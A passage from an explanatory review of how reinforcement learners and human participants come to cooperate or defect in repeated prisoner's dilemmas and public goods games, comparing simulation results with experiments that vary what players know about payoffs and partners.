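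Banchio and Mantegazza suggest a cleaner method, in which the learner updates both estimates after every round, using the payoff that the other action would have brought. Xu and Zhao show that such learners reach mutual defection from any starting estimates, even without exploring. But a learner that observes only its own payoffs cannot use this method, because a player can calculate the payoff of the action it didn't take only if it knows the payoff table and can tell what its partner did.

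A third approach is to stop changing behaviour while learning. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) describes players who keep the same policy for a long exploration phase and reconsider it only at the end, so that each faces a partner who behaves consistently. The method is much like Foster and Young's long days. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in which players could react to a changing state, if the phases were long enough, pairs typically reached an equilibrium within a few policy changes and stayed there.

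The effect of the step size depends on the game, so no single step size is safe for all games. A smaller step makes the averages more accurate, but players then need more experiments to move from one outcome to another. Xu and Zhao find that larger steps always bring defection back sooner when the benefit is about 2.3 times the cost. When the benefit is 4 times the cost and the players give future payoffs a weight of 0.99, the time until defection returns first falls and then rises as the step grows.

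Economists study these learners mainly because firms use algorithms to set prices. Banchio and Mantegazza consider two firms that can charge 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation harms customers. In earlier experiments with 100 possible prices, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that Q-learners kept prices above the competitive level if they updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, but competed if they updated their estimates for all prices. Coupled learning explains the difference. In other pricing experiments, such as those of Calvano and colleagues in 2020, the algorithms could remember past prices and learned to punish price cuts.

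### What a payoff reveals about the partner

In the running example, a learner can remember its partner's moves without seeing them, because it can infer each move from its own payoff. Even if some payoffs were the same, the learner could usually infer the move by also considering its own action. It only needs to know that the payoff table is fixed, that there is one partner with two actions, and which payoff goes with each pair of actions.

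Such a player can use tit-for-tat by cooperating after a payoff of 3 or 4 and defecting after a payoff of 1 or 0. It still observes only its own payoffs, but it knows much more about its situation than a participant in a black-box experiment.

Players can't infer a partner's move from their own payoff if a lottery decides the payoffs, as in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's noisy treatment, because a player can then get nothing even when the partner cooperates. The inference is also less useful in groups. In the public goods game with 40 units per player and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, a player who contributes 20 units and ends the round with 44 can work out that the three groupmates contributed 40 in total, but not how much each contributed. Under random matching, a player who identifies a defector won't meet the same person in the next round.

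In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) describe a player that doesn't need to interpret individual payoffs. It keeps a running average of all its payoffs, cooperates while the average is above a threshold, and defects otherwise. The threshold lies between the player's average payoff when both cooperate (3 in the running example) and its average when it cooperates with a defector (0).

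Two long-run guarantees provably hold for a broad class of games. If the partner always cooperates, both players receive the full payoff from cooperation. If the partner keeps the player's average payoff below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, a player facing a constant defector starts to defect once its average falls below 1.5. Both then earn only 1 a round, which is too little to bring the player's average back up to the threshold, so the player continues to defect.

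The guarantees leave some gaps, which are easy to calculate in the running example:

- A threshold below 1 offers little protection. At 0.6, a player facing a constant defector cooperates in 40% of rounds, which keeps its average at 0.6 and gives the defector 2.2.
- A partner can exploit the leniency of the rule. If it cooperates just over half the time, the player's average stays above 1.5 and the player keeps cooperating, so the partner earns almost 3.5.
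- A long history slows the response. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect for another 1,000 before the average fell to 1.5.

Peysakhovich and Lerer address the slow response by calculating a separate threshold for each point in the game. Their players judge a partner during play using only their own rewards, but need a lot of preparation. Before the game, the researchers train a selfish policy and a cooperative policy. To train the cooperative policy, they reward each player for its partner's success as well as its own. They then simulate many games to set the thresholds.

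The rule was tested in a game where two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but those that swim across mature and are worth 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. Players using the rule kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The rule did worse in a version of the video game Pong where scoring a point earned 1 and sometimes made the partner lose a large amount. The expected loss was always 2, but selfish partners took longer to detect when losses were rarer and larger. In short games with rare losses, defectors could exploit players who relied on past rewards, but not players who judged each action by its expected consequences. The latter had to see what their partner did.

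### Memory and foresight

Knowing the partner's last move does not by itself give a learner a reason to cooperate. Suppose a Q-learner keeps separate estimates for each of the four outcomes of the previous round and values only the current payoff. After each outcome, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the probability that the partner cooperates. If the estimates are accurate, the learner defects after all four outcomes.

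Foresight without memory does no better. A forward-looking Q-learner updates its estimate towards

payoff + δ × (highest current estimate),

where δ is again the weight on the next round. If it has only one estimate for each action, the second term is the same whichever action it takes. Foresight therefore can't make cooperation a best response, although it changes how fast the estimates adjust and so how long coupled learning lasts.

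A learner with both can discover that its choice now affects what the partner does next. Geng and colleagues find that two such learners have stable cooperative outcomes. In the running example, both can follow Grim if δ is above 1/3, or both can follow win-stay, lose-shift if δ is above 1/2. These thresholds are the same as for fully informed players who reason about the repeated game. Unlike coupled learners, these players cooperate because it is in their own interest, given how the partner responds.

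Grim becomes unstable when δ is high and exploration is rare, while win-stay, lose-shift remains stable. Tit-for-tat is not a resting point, because the best reply to it is to always cooperate if δ is above 1/3 and to always defect if δ is lower. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) also finds that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for Q-learners with enough foresight, in a model where players take turns learning while the other's strategy stays fixed.

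Stability means only that players who already follow a rule will keep it. Always defecting is also stable, however much the two learners value future payoffs, so whether they reach cooperation depends on how their strategies change as they learn. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if it begins with sufficiently optimistic estimates and updates them in small steps. As lower-than-expected payoffs reduce its estimates, it begins to cooperate after mutual defection, and then it learns to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation.

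Chance can also move learners out of mutual defection. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) examines learners that remember one round, weight future payoffs heavily, explore rarely and take small steps. Random variation in their experience roughly doubles their final cooperation rate, to as much as 80%. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schafer, 2026) derives a boundary that predicts when learners will spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. In extensive simulations, this boundary is a strong predictor of when defection does not dominate.

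Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, reproduce a map of the results for two Q-learners with different steps and degrees of foresight. The payoffs are T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and the players explore 1% of the time. The map has three regions:

| Step (learning rate) | Weight on future payoffs | Outcome |
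|---|---|---|
| Small | High | High cooperation |
| Small | Low | Some cooperation |
| Too large for the players to retain past experience | Any | Mostly defection |

The boundaries are curved, so the table simplifies them. In the cooperative region, the players behave much like win-stay, lose-shift players. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), apparently the source of the map, reports that players with less memory or foresight tolerate each other's defections, and cooperation then becomes unstable. Near the boundary between high cooperation and defection, one player often earns considerably more than the other.

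This is a milder dilemma than the running example, with a benefit 6 times the cost. Under Geng and colleagues' conditions, Grim is stable here when δ is above 1/6, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable when δ is above 1/5. Neither strategy can sustain cooperation among players with less foresight, whose δ is below 1/6. Their cooperation probably comes from biased estimates, as in coupled learning, though the map alone can't confirm this.

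### Learning which strategy to use

Another way to relax myopia is to reinforce whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat, instead of single actions, as Erev and Roth did. Suppose two players meet for matches of ten rounds and each chooses a strategy for the whole match. The running example gives these total payoffs to the player whose strategy is on the left:

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
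|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 13 | 10 |

The choice between strategies is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat has a higher average payoff if the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player is above 1 in 18. A learner that only averages match payoffs can therefore learn to cooperate even if its estimates are unbiased. Within a match, it needs to know its partner's last move, which it can see or infer from its own payoff.

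Much of this success comes from giving the player a short list of strategies that includes a good reciprocal one. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let players search among all strategies that depend on the previous round. Each player repeatedly considers a small random change to its strategy and adopts the change if it would raise its own long-run payoff against the partner's current strategy. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, only about 6% of 100,000 simulated pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended up defecting. Pairs that started out always defecting kept defecting.

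*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* found that changing partners can reverse this result for players who adjust their strategies gradually. It also reports good outcomes in large populations when players test random changes instead of calculating the best direction. Geng and colleagues also obtain high cooperation when members of a population learn which of many reciprocal strategies to use. The population moves from constant defection to tit-for-tat, and then to a more generous version that sometimes forgives a defection. It then cycles among several strategies while cooperation stays close to 100%.

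In all of these simulations, players compare the expected long-run payoffs of strategies, so none fully represents a player that learns only from experience. A player that could observe only realised payoffs would have to try each strategy for many rounds, and its partner would be changing during those rounds too.

### When some players learn faster than others

Differences in how fast individual players learn can also decide the outcome. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 players, each of whom plays a long repeated game with everyone else. Each player has one probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, called reciprocity, and another of cooperating after the other player has defected, called forgiveness. At each step, all players adjust both probabilities in the direction that raises their own average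 payoff fastest.

When all players had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it settled on generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as it would have under full cooperation. The benefit of cooperating was twice its cost in both cases.

A player gains by cooperating more only if the others respond strongly enough, meaning that their reciprocity minus their forgiveness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. That ratio is again 1/3 in the running example, but here the others actually respond. At the start, strategies are random and most players respond too weakly, so everyone becomes less forgiving. Fast learners also lose much of their reciprocity, while slow learners keep more of theirs. By the time forgiveness has almost disappeared, enough slow learners with high reciprocity may remain to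 make cooperation worthwhile. The others then become more reciprocal, and forgiveness later recovers.

These differences are between players, whereas coupled learning arises when one player updates its estimates for two actions at different speeds. Defection returns between Q-learners if each player updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed. It also returns in Wolfe and Plotkin's population if all players learn at the same overall speed, but for an unrelated reason.

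Wolfe and Plotkin call their players myopic because they make only small local changes, although they base each change on payoffs over the whole repeated game. The players also know much more than their own past payoffs, since each knows exactly how a slight change in either probability would affect its average payoff against all 2,500 strategies in the population. A payoff-only learner would have to estimate those effects by trial and error while the other players were also changing their strategies, and the simulations do not show whether slow learners would then still preserve enough reciprocity.

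## Payoff-only and fully informed players compared

A modeller can give simulated players any information, but an experimenter studying people has to run the same game with several groups and tell each group a different amount about it. In a social dilemma, extra information could encourage either defection or cooperation. A player with the payoff table can see that defecting is dominant without spending dozens of rounds finding out. But the same player can also see that both players would earn more if they both cooperated, and a player who sees the partner's moves can tell whether the partner is cooperating.

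### Pairs at four levels of information

Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013), in *A Description–Experience Gap in Social Interactions*, had 240 people at Carnegie Mellon University play 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with the same anonymous partner throughout. The participants did not know how long the game would last. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −10 points. Each point was worth one cent, on top of a fixed payment of $10.

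This is a much harsher dilemma than the running example. Defecting earns 9 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, and a partner's cooperation is worth 11 points, compared with 1 and 3 in the running example.

All players saw their own choices and payoffs. Each of the four conditions had 30 pairs, and each added something to the one before:

| What players knew | Cooperation | Both cooperated | Both defected | Change in cooperation per 25 rounds |
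|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices and payoffs only | 21% | 6% | 64% | −2.3 points |
| Also that they had a partner | 21% | 6% | 61% | −2.2 points |
| Also the partner's moves and payoffs | 31% | 20% | 57% | +1.7 points |
| Also the payoff table | 43% | 34% | 48% | +2.9 points |

Cooperation rates began fairly close together across conditions and then spread apart. Assuming linear trends, cooperation fell from about 29% to 13% in the two conditions with the least information and rose from about 33% to 53% in the condition with the most. Rapoport and Chammah found a gap of similar size in 1965. According to Martin and colleagues, players in that study cooperated 46% of the time if they could see the payoff table and 22% if they learned the payoffs from experience alone.

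The players with the least information therefore moved towards the best response, as a learner with accurate averages would. These payoffs make the best response unusually easy to find. By Burton-Chellew and West's measure, a player has a 45% influence on their own payoff here, compared with 25% in the running example. If the partner chooses by coin toss every round and the player tries each action five times, cooperating has a 0.1% chance of producing the higher average, compared with 17% in the running example.

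The payoffs also allow biased averages to sustain cooperation between Q-learners only under narrow conditions. By Banchio and Mantegazza's formula, coupled learning has a cooperative resting point in this game only if the exploration rate is below about 10%. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how uninformed people would play a milder dilemma, where they could learn less from their own payoffs.

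The players who knew only their own payoffs defected after 82% of their partner's defections, which counts against exact win-stay, lose-shift. Zero is a natural threshold between winning and losing here, since T and R are gains and P and S are losses. Two players using the rule with that threshold would soon settle on cooperation. They would defect after a partner's defection only if they had just cooperated themselves. Given how often each outcome occurred, they would do so after about 19% of their partner's defections.

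### Why knowing about a partner changed nothing

Players who knew they had a partner but could not see the partner's moves cooperated no more than players who did not know they had one. Colman and colleagues found a similar result in the minimal social situation, where telling pairs about each other did not reliably help them.

As in the running example, players could in principle have inferred their partner's moves from their own payoffs and played tit-for-tat. Both players might also have happened to adopt win-stay, lose-shift. Martin and colleagues thought both possibilities unlikely, because each requires a good deal of insight from two people at once.

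The players' reactions suggest that few of them managed it. One way to measure a reaction is to compare how often players cooperated after their partner had cooperated with how often they did so after their partner had defected:

| What players knew | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Defected after partner defected | Average difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices and payoffs only | 27% | 82% | 9 points |
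| Also that they had a partner | 22% | 81% | 4 points |
| Also the partner's moves and payoffs | 47% | 83% | 29 points |
| Also the payoff table | 57% | 77% | 34 points |

The 4-point difference was not statistically significant. A player who knows that a partner exists but does not react to the partner's moves gives that partner no reason to cooperate, and has no evidence that cooperating would bring anything in return. Once players could see their partners' moves, they became much more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation. They were about equally likely to answer defection with defection in all four conditions, so information had its effect mainly by increasing reward and hardly at all by increasing punishment.

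Even the fully informed players did not react strongly enough, on average, to make cooperation profitable in the short run. A cooperative choice reduced a player's payoff by 9 points. If it raised the partner's chance of cooperating by 34 percentage points, the player gained about 3.7 points on average in the next round. The measurements may overstate the reaction, because two players who go through cooperative and uncooperative phases at the same time will appear to respond to each other even if they do not.

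But the share of rounds in which both players cooperated varied widely between pairs. Its standard deviation was 38 percentage points around a mean of 34%, so some pairs must have cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever. If every fully informed player had cooperated 43% of the time, independently of their partner, both players in a pair would have cooperated in only 18% of rounds. The same calculation gives 4% for the condition with the least information, close to the observed 6%.

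One would expect that variety from forward-looking players. Grim can sustain cooperation in this game if the chance of another round is at least 9/11, or 82%. Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test, in which the other player may be a permanent defector, requires 90%, or an average of nine more rounds. Players in a 200-round game with no announced end could reasonably have expected that many. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and a pair that has settled on it cannot escape it just by knowing the payoff table.

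Information also improved earnings, although pairs lost money on average in every condition:

| What players knew | Pair's average total over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Own choices and payoffs only | −232 points |
| Also that they had a partner | −220 points |
| Also the partner's moves and payoffs | −149 points |
| Also the payoff table | −54 points |

Two perfect myopic best responders would have lost 400 points, and two steady cooperators would have gained 400. The benefit of information came entirely from mutual cooperation. Among pairs that cooperated equally often, those with more information earned slightly less, though the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.07). Informed players who failed to establish cooperation tended to defect together, whereas less informed players more often chose differently from each other, which lost the pair fewer points.

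For logistical reasons, Martin and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to conditions, though they spread the conditions over the course of the study. The two members of a pair influence each other, so the 240 participants provide 120 independent observations. At the level of pairs, the payoff table made no significant difference to mutual cooperation once players could see each other's moves and payoffs (p = 0.11). The evidence that the table itself affects cooperation is therefore weaker than the evidence that seeing the partner's moves and payoffs does.

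The instructions also called the other person an "opponent" in every condition except the one where players did not know there was another person. If the word made people more competitive, it could have hidden a small benefit of knowing that the other person existed.

### Groups with and without the rules

Burton-Chellew and West ran a comparable test with groups in 2013, in an experiment that Nax and colleagues later analysed for signs of trial-and-error search. Besides the black box, the experiment had a standard condition, in which people knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions, and an enhanced condition, in which they also saw their groupmates' earnings.

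The black box and standard conditions gave almost the same result at the low rate of return, which makes the game a dilemma. Average contributions began at 40–50% and declined to about 15% by the final round. By then most people in both conditions contributed nothing, while about 4% still contributed everything.

Burton-Chellew and West treat the black box as a baseline. It shows how contributions change when self-interested people know nothing about the game and can learn only from what they earn. They argue that if information about the rules and the other players doesn't change this pattern, learning from payoffs is the simplest explanation for the informed players' behavior too. Anyone who explains the informed players' decline differently has to treat the match between the two groups as a coincidence.

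The two curves could plausibly be similar by coincidence, however. People who know nothing about a box may well choose amounts that average about half because they have no reason to prefer one end of the range. Informed people can also average about half if some want to contribute everything and others nothing. Average contributions in both groups then have room to fall, and players have little reason to raise them. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at individual decisions or changing what people see.

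Nax and colleagues report that, in the two informed conditions of the dilemma, contributions were lower when people saw their groupmates' earnings than when they saw only contributions. Fiala and Suetens found the same pattern in other experiments, although someone who understands the rules can work out the earnings from the contributions.

At the high rate of return, where contributing everything is the best response, information helped people find it, and contributions rose most slowly in the black box. But even players who knew the rules tended to split into those who learned to contribute everything and those who did not. Nax and colleagues suggest that some of the informed players never fully understood that they had a dominant action, or that they cared about earning more than their groupmates, which no one can do by contributing everything.

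In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) compared how well different behavioural rules explain individual decisions when players have different amounts of information. A rule in which players try to increase their own income explained the decisions best. Some of the players who saw only their groupmates' contributions seemed to cooperate conditionally, giving more when others did, but this behaviour disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer. When players seemed to care about their groupmates' payoffs at all, they were more inclined to reduce than to increase them.

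The last finding makes the others harder to interpret. Conditional cooperation could disappear because seeing earnings makes people want to come out ahead, rather than because it corrects a misunderstanding. Both explanations predict the same fall in contributions.

### Separating payoff information from social information

When groupmates contribute less, a player's own payoff also falls, so it is hard to tell which change the player is responding to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment showed people only one of the two changes.

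The experiment had 616 participants in Lausanne, in 154 groups of four that stayed together for nine rounds. Each player had 20 units per round, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.4. The groups differed only in what they saw after each round. Everyone received a standard explanation of the rules, answered practice questions and knew how many rounds there would be, so even players whose only feedback was their own earnings were not in a black box.

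| Feedback after each round | Groups | Average fall in contributions per round | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 points | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own payoffs, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. Contributions ended higher than they began in 17% of the groups that saw only contributions, but in only one of the 40 groups that saw only payoffs.

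The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Suppose a player contributes 10 units and learns that the groupmates contributed 30 in total. A player who understands the rules can calculate that they end the round with 10 + 0.4 × 40, or 26 units. Displaying the 26 adds no information, yet contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster in groups that saw such figures (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). Because the experimenters assigned the feedback at random, the display must have caused the difference.

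Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that social information had a negligible effect, which goes further than their data allow. Contributions declined 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw their groupmates' contributions than in groups that received no feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster. Social information could therefore have had as large an effect as payoffs, and the data cannot rule this out partly because only 21 groups received no feedback.

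The fourth row resembles ordinary experiments, so we can use the figures to roughly divide up the decline in those experiments. The decline in that row is 3.4 points a round, of which about 1.0 occurs without feedback. If we add social information next and payoffs last, social information contributes 0.9 points and payoffs 1.5. If we add payoffs first, they contribute 2.6 points, and social information then slightly reduces the decline. Payoffs contribute more in either order. The decline without feedback can't come from learning about payoffs or groupmates, although people could have reread the instructions and reconsidered.

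### What people do when their groupmates are computers

Once before and once after the main game, the Lausanne participants chose how much to contribute in a group with three computers that contributed at random. The instructions explained that nobody else could gain from their contributions. In the test before the main game, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. The average was only slightly higher, at about 47%, when they began the main game with human groupmates.

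Contributions to computers fell to between 27% and 35% in the second test, depending on what people had seen during the main game. Those who had seen their payoffs improved most. Losing patience with free-riders would give people no reason to treat a random computer differently, so this change looks like learning about the game.

Answers to a question at the end gave further evidence of confusion. The experimenters asked whether someone who wanted to maximise their earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because contributing nothing earns the most whatever the others contribute. Only 25% gave this answer, while 53% said yes and 19% said sometimes.

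Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that someone who believes the best contribution depends on what others do would match their groupmates out of self-interest, as in a Stag Hunt, and so would look like a fair-minded conditional cooperator. The shares of people answering yes and no are also similar to the shares that other experiments classify as conditional cooperators and free-riders. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the corresponding groups contain the same people.

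Contributions to computers are also an imperfect measure of confusion. Of the 153 people who answered the question correctly, 105 had given something to the computers in the first test, and 75 still did in the second. They knew that the best contribution did not depend on the others, though some may not have realised that it was zero. Burton-Chellew and West concede that games with computers cannot rule out a psychological urge to help even a machine. Everyone also played with the computers first, so some people may have repeated a similar amount when they played with humans.

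When asked about their motives with human groupmates, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 6% chose making more than others, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose maximising the group's earnings. These are self-reports from people who had just watched contributions decline, but two in five still described a social motive.

### Disappointed cooperators

The main alternative to the learning explanation assumes that people understand the game and are willing to contribute if others do. Their contributions can still decline. If everyone contributes 90% of what their average groupmate contributed in the previous round, an average contribution of 50% in the first round falls to 19% by the tenth, even though nobody is confused or set out to free-ride.

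Fischbacher and Gächter tested this account in 2010. They first asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates, then had them play a repeated game and state what they expected the others to contribute. The answers helped predict what people did later. On average, people only partly matched their groupmates' contributions, which is enough to make contributions decline.

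Supporters of the learning explanation reply that people give similar answers when their groupmates are computers. A player who mistakenly thinks that matching pays will say so when asked, and then act on it. Stated preferences can therefore predict behaviour accurately without showing why people hold them.

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, raise a different difficulty for the disappointment account, which usually assumes that people's willingness to match others stays the same and only their expectations fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite this paper as evidence that the apparent preference for conditional cooperation itself weakens with experience. That would fit people learning that matching does not pay, but also people becoming less generous after others have taken advantage of them, so it counts against fixed preferences more than against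 social preferences in general.

Andreoni's restart effect, first reported in 1988, is an older objection to the view that contributions fall because players learn. At the end of a public goods game in which contributions had fallen, Andreoni announced that the players would start again, and contributions jumped back up. Players who had learned that contributing costs them money should not have forgotten it so quickly.

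Burton-Chellew studied this effect again in 2022, in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*. The jump in contributions disappeared when groupmates could not see one another's contributions, which suggests that people had hoped to influence the others. It still occurred when people knowingly played with computers, which suggests confusion. Both findings weaken the case for altruism, but neither fits a player who only repeats actions that paid off. Someone who contributes to influence others is looking ahead, and a pure payoff-only learner would not respond to the announcement of a restart.

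In 1995, Andreoni estimated that about half of the people who cooperated were confused about the incentives, and that the other half understood them and chose to cooperate anyway. The Lausanne tests imply that a larger share were confused, since people gave almost as much to computers as to humans. Both estimates depend heavily on how the experimenter removes the social motive, and on whether the contributions that remain really come from confusion.

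*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes a more direct approach, in which some participants were told which strategy was best for themselves and which was best for the group, while others received only the standard instructions. If most contributions were mistakes, this information should have removed most of them. The paper's conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that confusion cannot explain contribution patterns. This evidence concerns the level of contributions and people's willingness to match others, so it does not contradict the finding that payoff displays speed up the decline in contributions among people who have only the standard instructions.

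In *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, Camerer (2013) replied to Burton-Chellew and West's original experiment soon after it appeared. He accepted that their way of comparing preferences with mistakes might be useful, especially for studying other species, but argued that evidence from other experimental treatments, different cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial and not merely mistaken. Much of this evidence comes from outside repeated public goods games, so it bears more on whether social preferences exist than on why contributions fall in these experiments.

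More recent work has not ended the dispute. Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, study a social dilemma in which people choose cooperation over defection although neither benefits them more. They find that neither smoothed best responses nor misplaced optimism about what others will do can explain the high rate of cooperation, but a model in which people care about others' payoffs can. They had to generalise the standard version of this model, however, because it does not predict how cooperation fell when the payoffs changed.

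Other researchers already treat learning from payoffs as established. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* uses it to predict that people will respond to mere disapproval at first, then ignore it once they learn that it does not reduce their payoffs. The paper bases this premise on the studies by Burton-Chellew and his co-authors, so it is not independent evidence that people learn from payoffs.

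The two explanations are compatible. The strongest evidence for learning is the random assignment in Lausanne, which shows that people respond to payoffs they could have calculated, as fully informed conditional cooperators would not. The strongest evidence for conditional cooperation comes from experiments that explain the best strategy to players, which suggest that a good deal of cooperation survives when people know what it costs them. A typical group may well contain some people who are still learning and others who understand the game and are losing patience. As the learners contributed less, they would give the conditional cooperators more reason to cut their own contributions, which would lower the learners' payoffs and prompt them to try something else.

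### Best responders and reinforcement learners on networks

Simulations can separate the rules more clearly than experiments, because the modeller knows which rule each player follows. A common setting is a network in which each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours at once and must choose the same action towards all of them. In the running example, a player with four neighbours earns 4 more in total by defecting, however many of them cooperate. Myopic best responders who know the payoffs therefore defect in every round on any network, whatever its shape.

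People in network experiments instead show what researchers call moody conditional cooperation. They are more likely to cooperate again after cooperating if many of their neighbours cooperated, but after defecting they tend to go on defecting whatever their neighbours did.

In *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez examined what kind of learning could produce moody conditional cooperation. Their simulated players differed in how they responded to their neighbours' cooperation, and adjusted these responses over time. The rules tested for making these adjustments included copying more successful neighbours, best response and reinforcement learning. Only reinforcement learning led to stable moody conditional cooperation of the kind people show.

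This comparison covers only the models tested, so an untested rule might fit as well or better. The players also used more than their own payoffs, because they could see how many neighbours had cooperated. Reinforcement determined how they learned to use this information. A person can have full information about a game and still learn what to do with it by trial and error, which is also how Nax and colleagues interpret the search patterns of their informed participants.

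### Why information helps pairs more than groups

Seeing the other player's moves raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points among Martin and colleagues' pairs. In groups, seeing others' contributions made no clear difference to the average contribution, and seeing others' payoffs lowered it. One reason is that a player in a pair who stops cooperating with a defector hurts only the defector, while a player in a group of four who stops contributing hurts all three groupmates equally, including the two who still contribute.

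Rewards are diluted in the same way. In the game that Martin and colleagues used, a player who cooperates loses 9 points, but a partner who copies the move gives back 11 in the next round. In one of the Lausanne groups, contributing one extra unit costs a player 0.6. If each groupmate matches the average contribution of the other three players, each gives a third of a unit more in the next round. Together, they contribute one more unit, which returns only 0.4 to the player.

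The player gets more back in later rounds because the groupmates also respond to one another. With perfect matching, the player has a net gain after two rounds. But if people match only half of any change, as imperfect conditional cooperators might, the total return never exceeds 0.3, and the extra unit is a loss however long the game lasts.

The pairs also played longer, for 200 rounds, and did not know when they would stop, while the Lausanne groups knew that they had nine rounds. A player who expects the game to end soon has less reason to encourage a groupmate to cooperate in later rounds. In the 2013 experiment, the computer formed new groups every round, so any cooperation a player encouraged mostly benefited strangers.

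The effect of information also depends on what it makes obvious. Players who saw their partner's moves could notice that cooperation was sometimes returned, while players who saw a list of earnings in a group could notice only that the lowest contributor had earned the most, which is true in every round of a linear public goods game. A careful player could have worked out much of what either display showed, but the two displays drew attention to different lessons.

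In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) let people interact in a competitive environment and varied their access to information about their own payoffs. In the long run, those with access cooperated less. People started with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better adapted ones, but those with more payoff information were less likely to switch to the rules that favour cooperation.

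This finding makes it unlikely that information would start to help groups just because games lasted longer. It also shows that the kind of information matters. In Martin and colleagues' experiment, the clearest improvement came when players could see what their partner did and earned, and adding the payoff table had a less certain effect. In Lausanne, information about the player's own earnings reduced contributions.

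None of these experiments varied group size and players' information together while holding everything else constant. The pairs and groups also differed in payoffs, number of rounds, and whether people chose between two actions or from a range of amounts. The dilution of rewards follows from the arithmetic of the game, but it is still unclear how much of the difference it explains.
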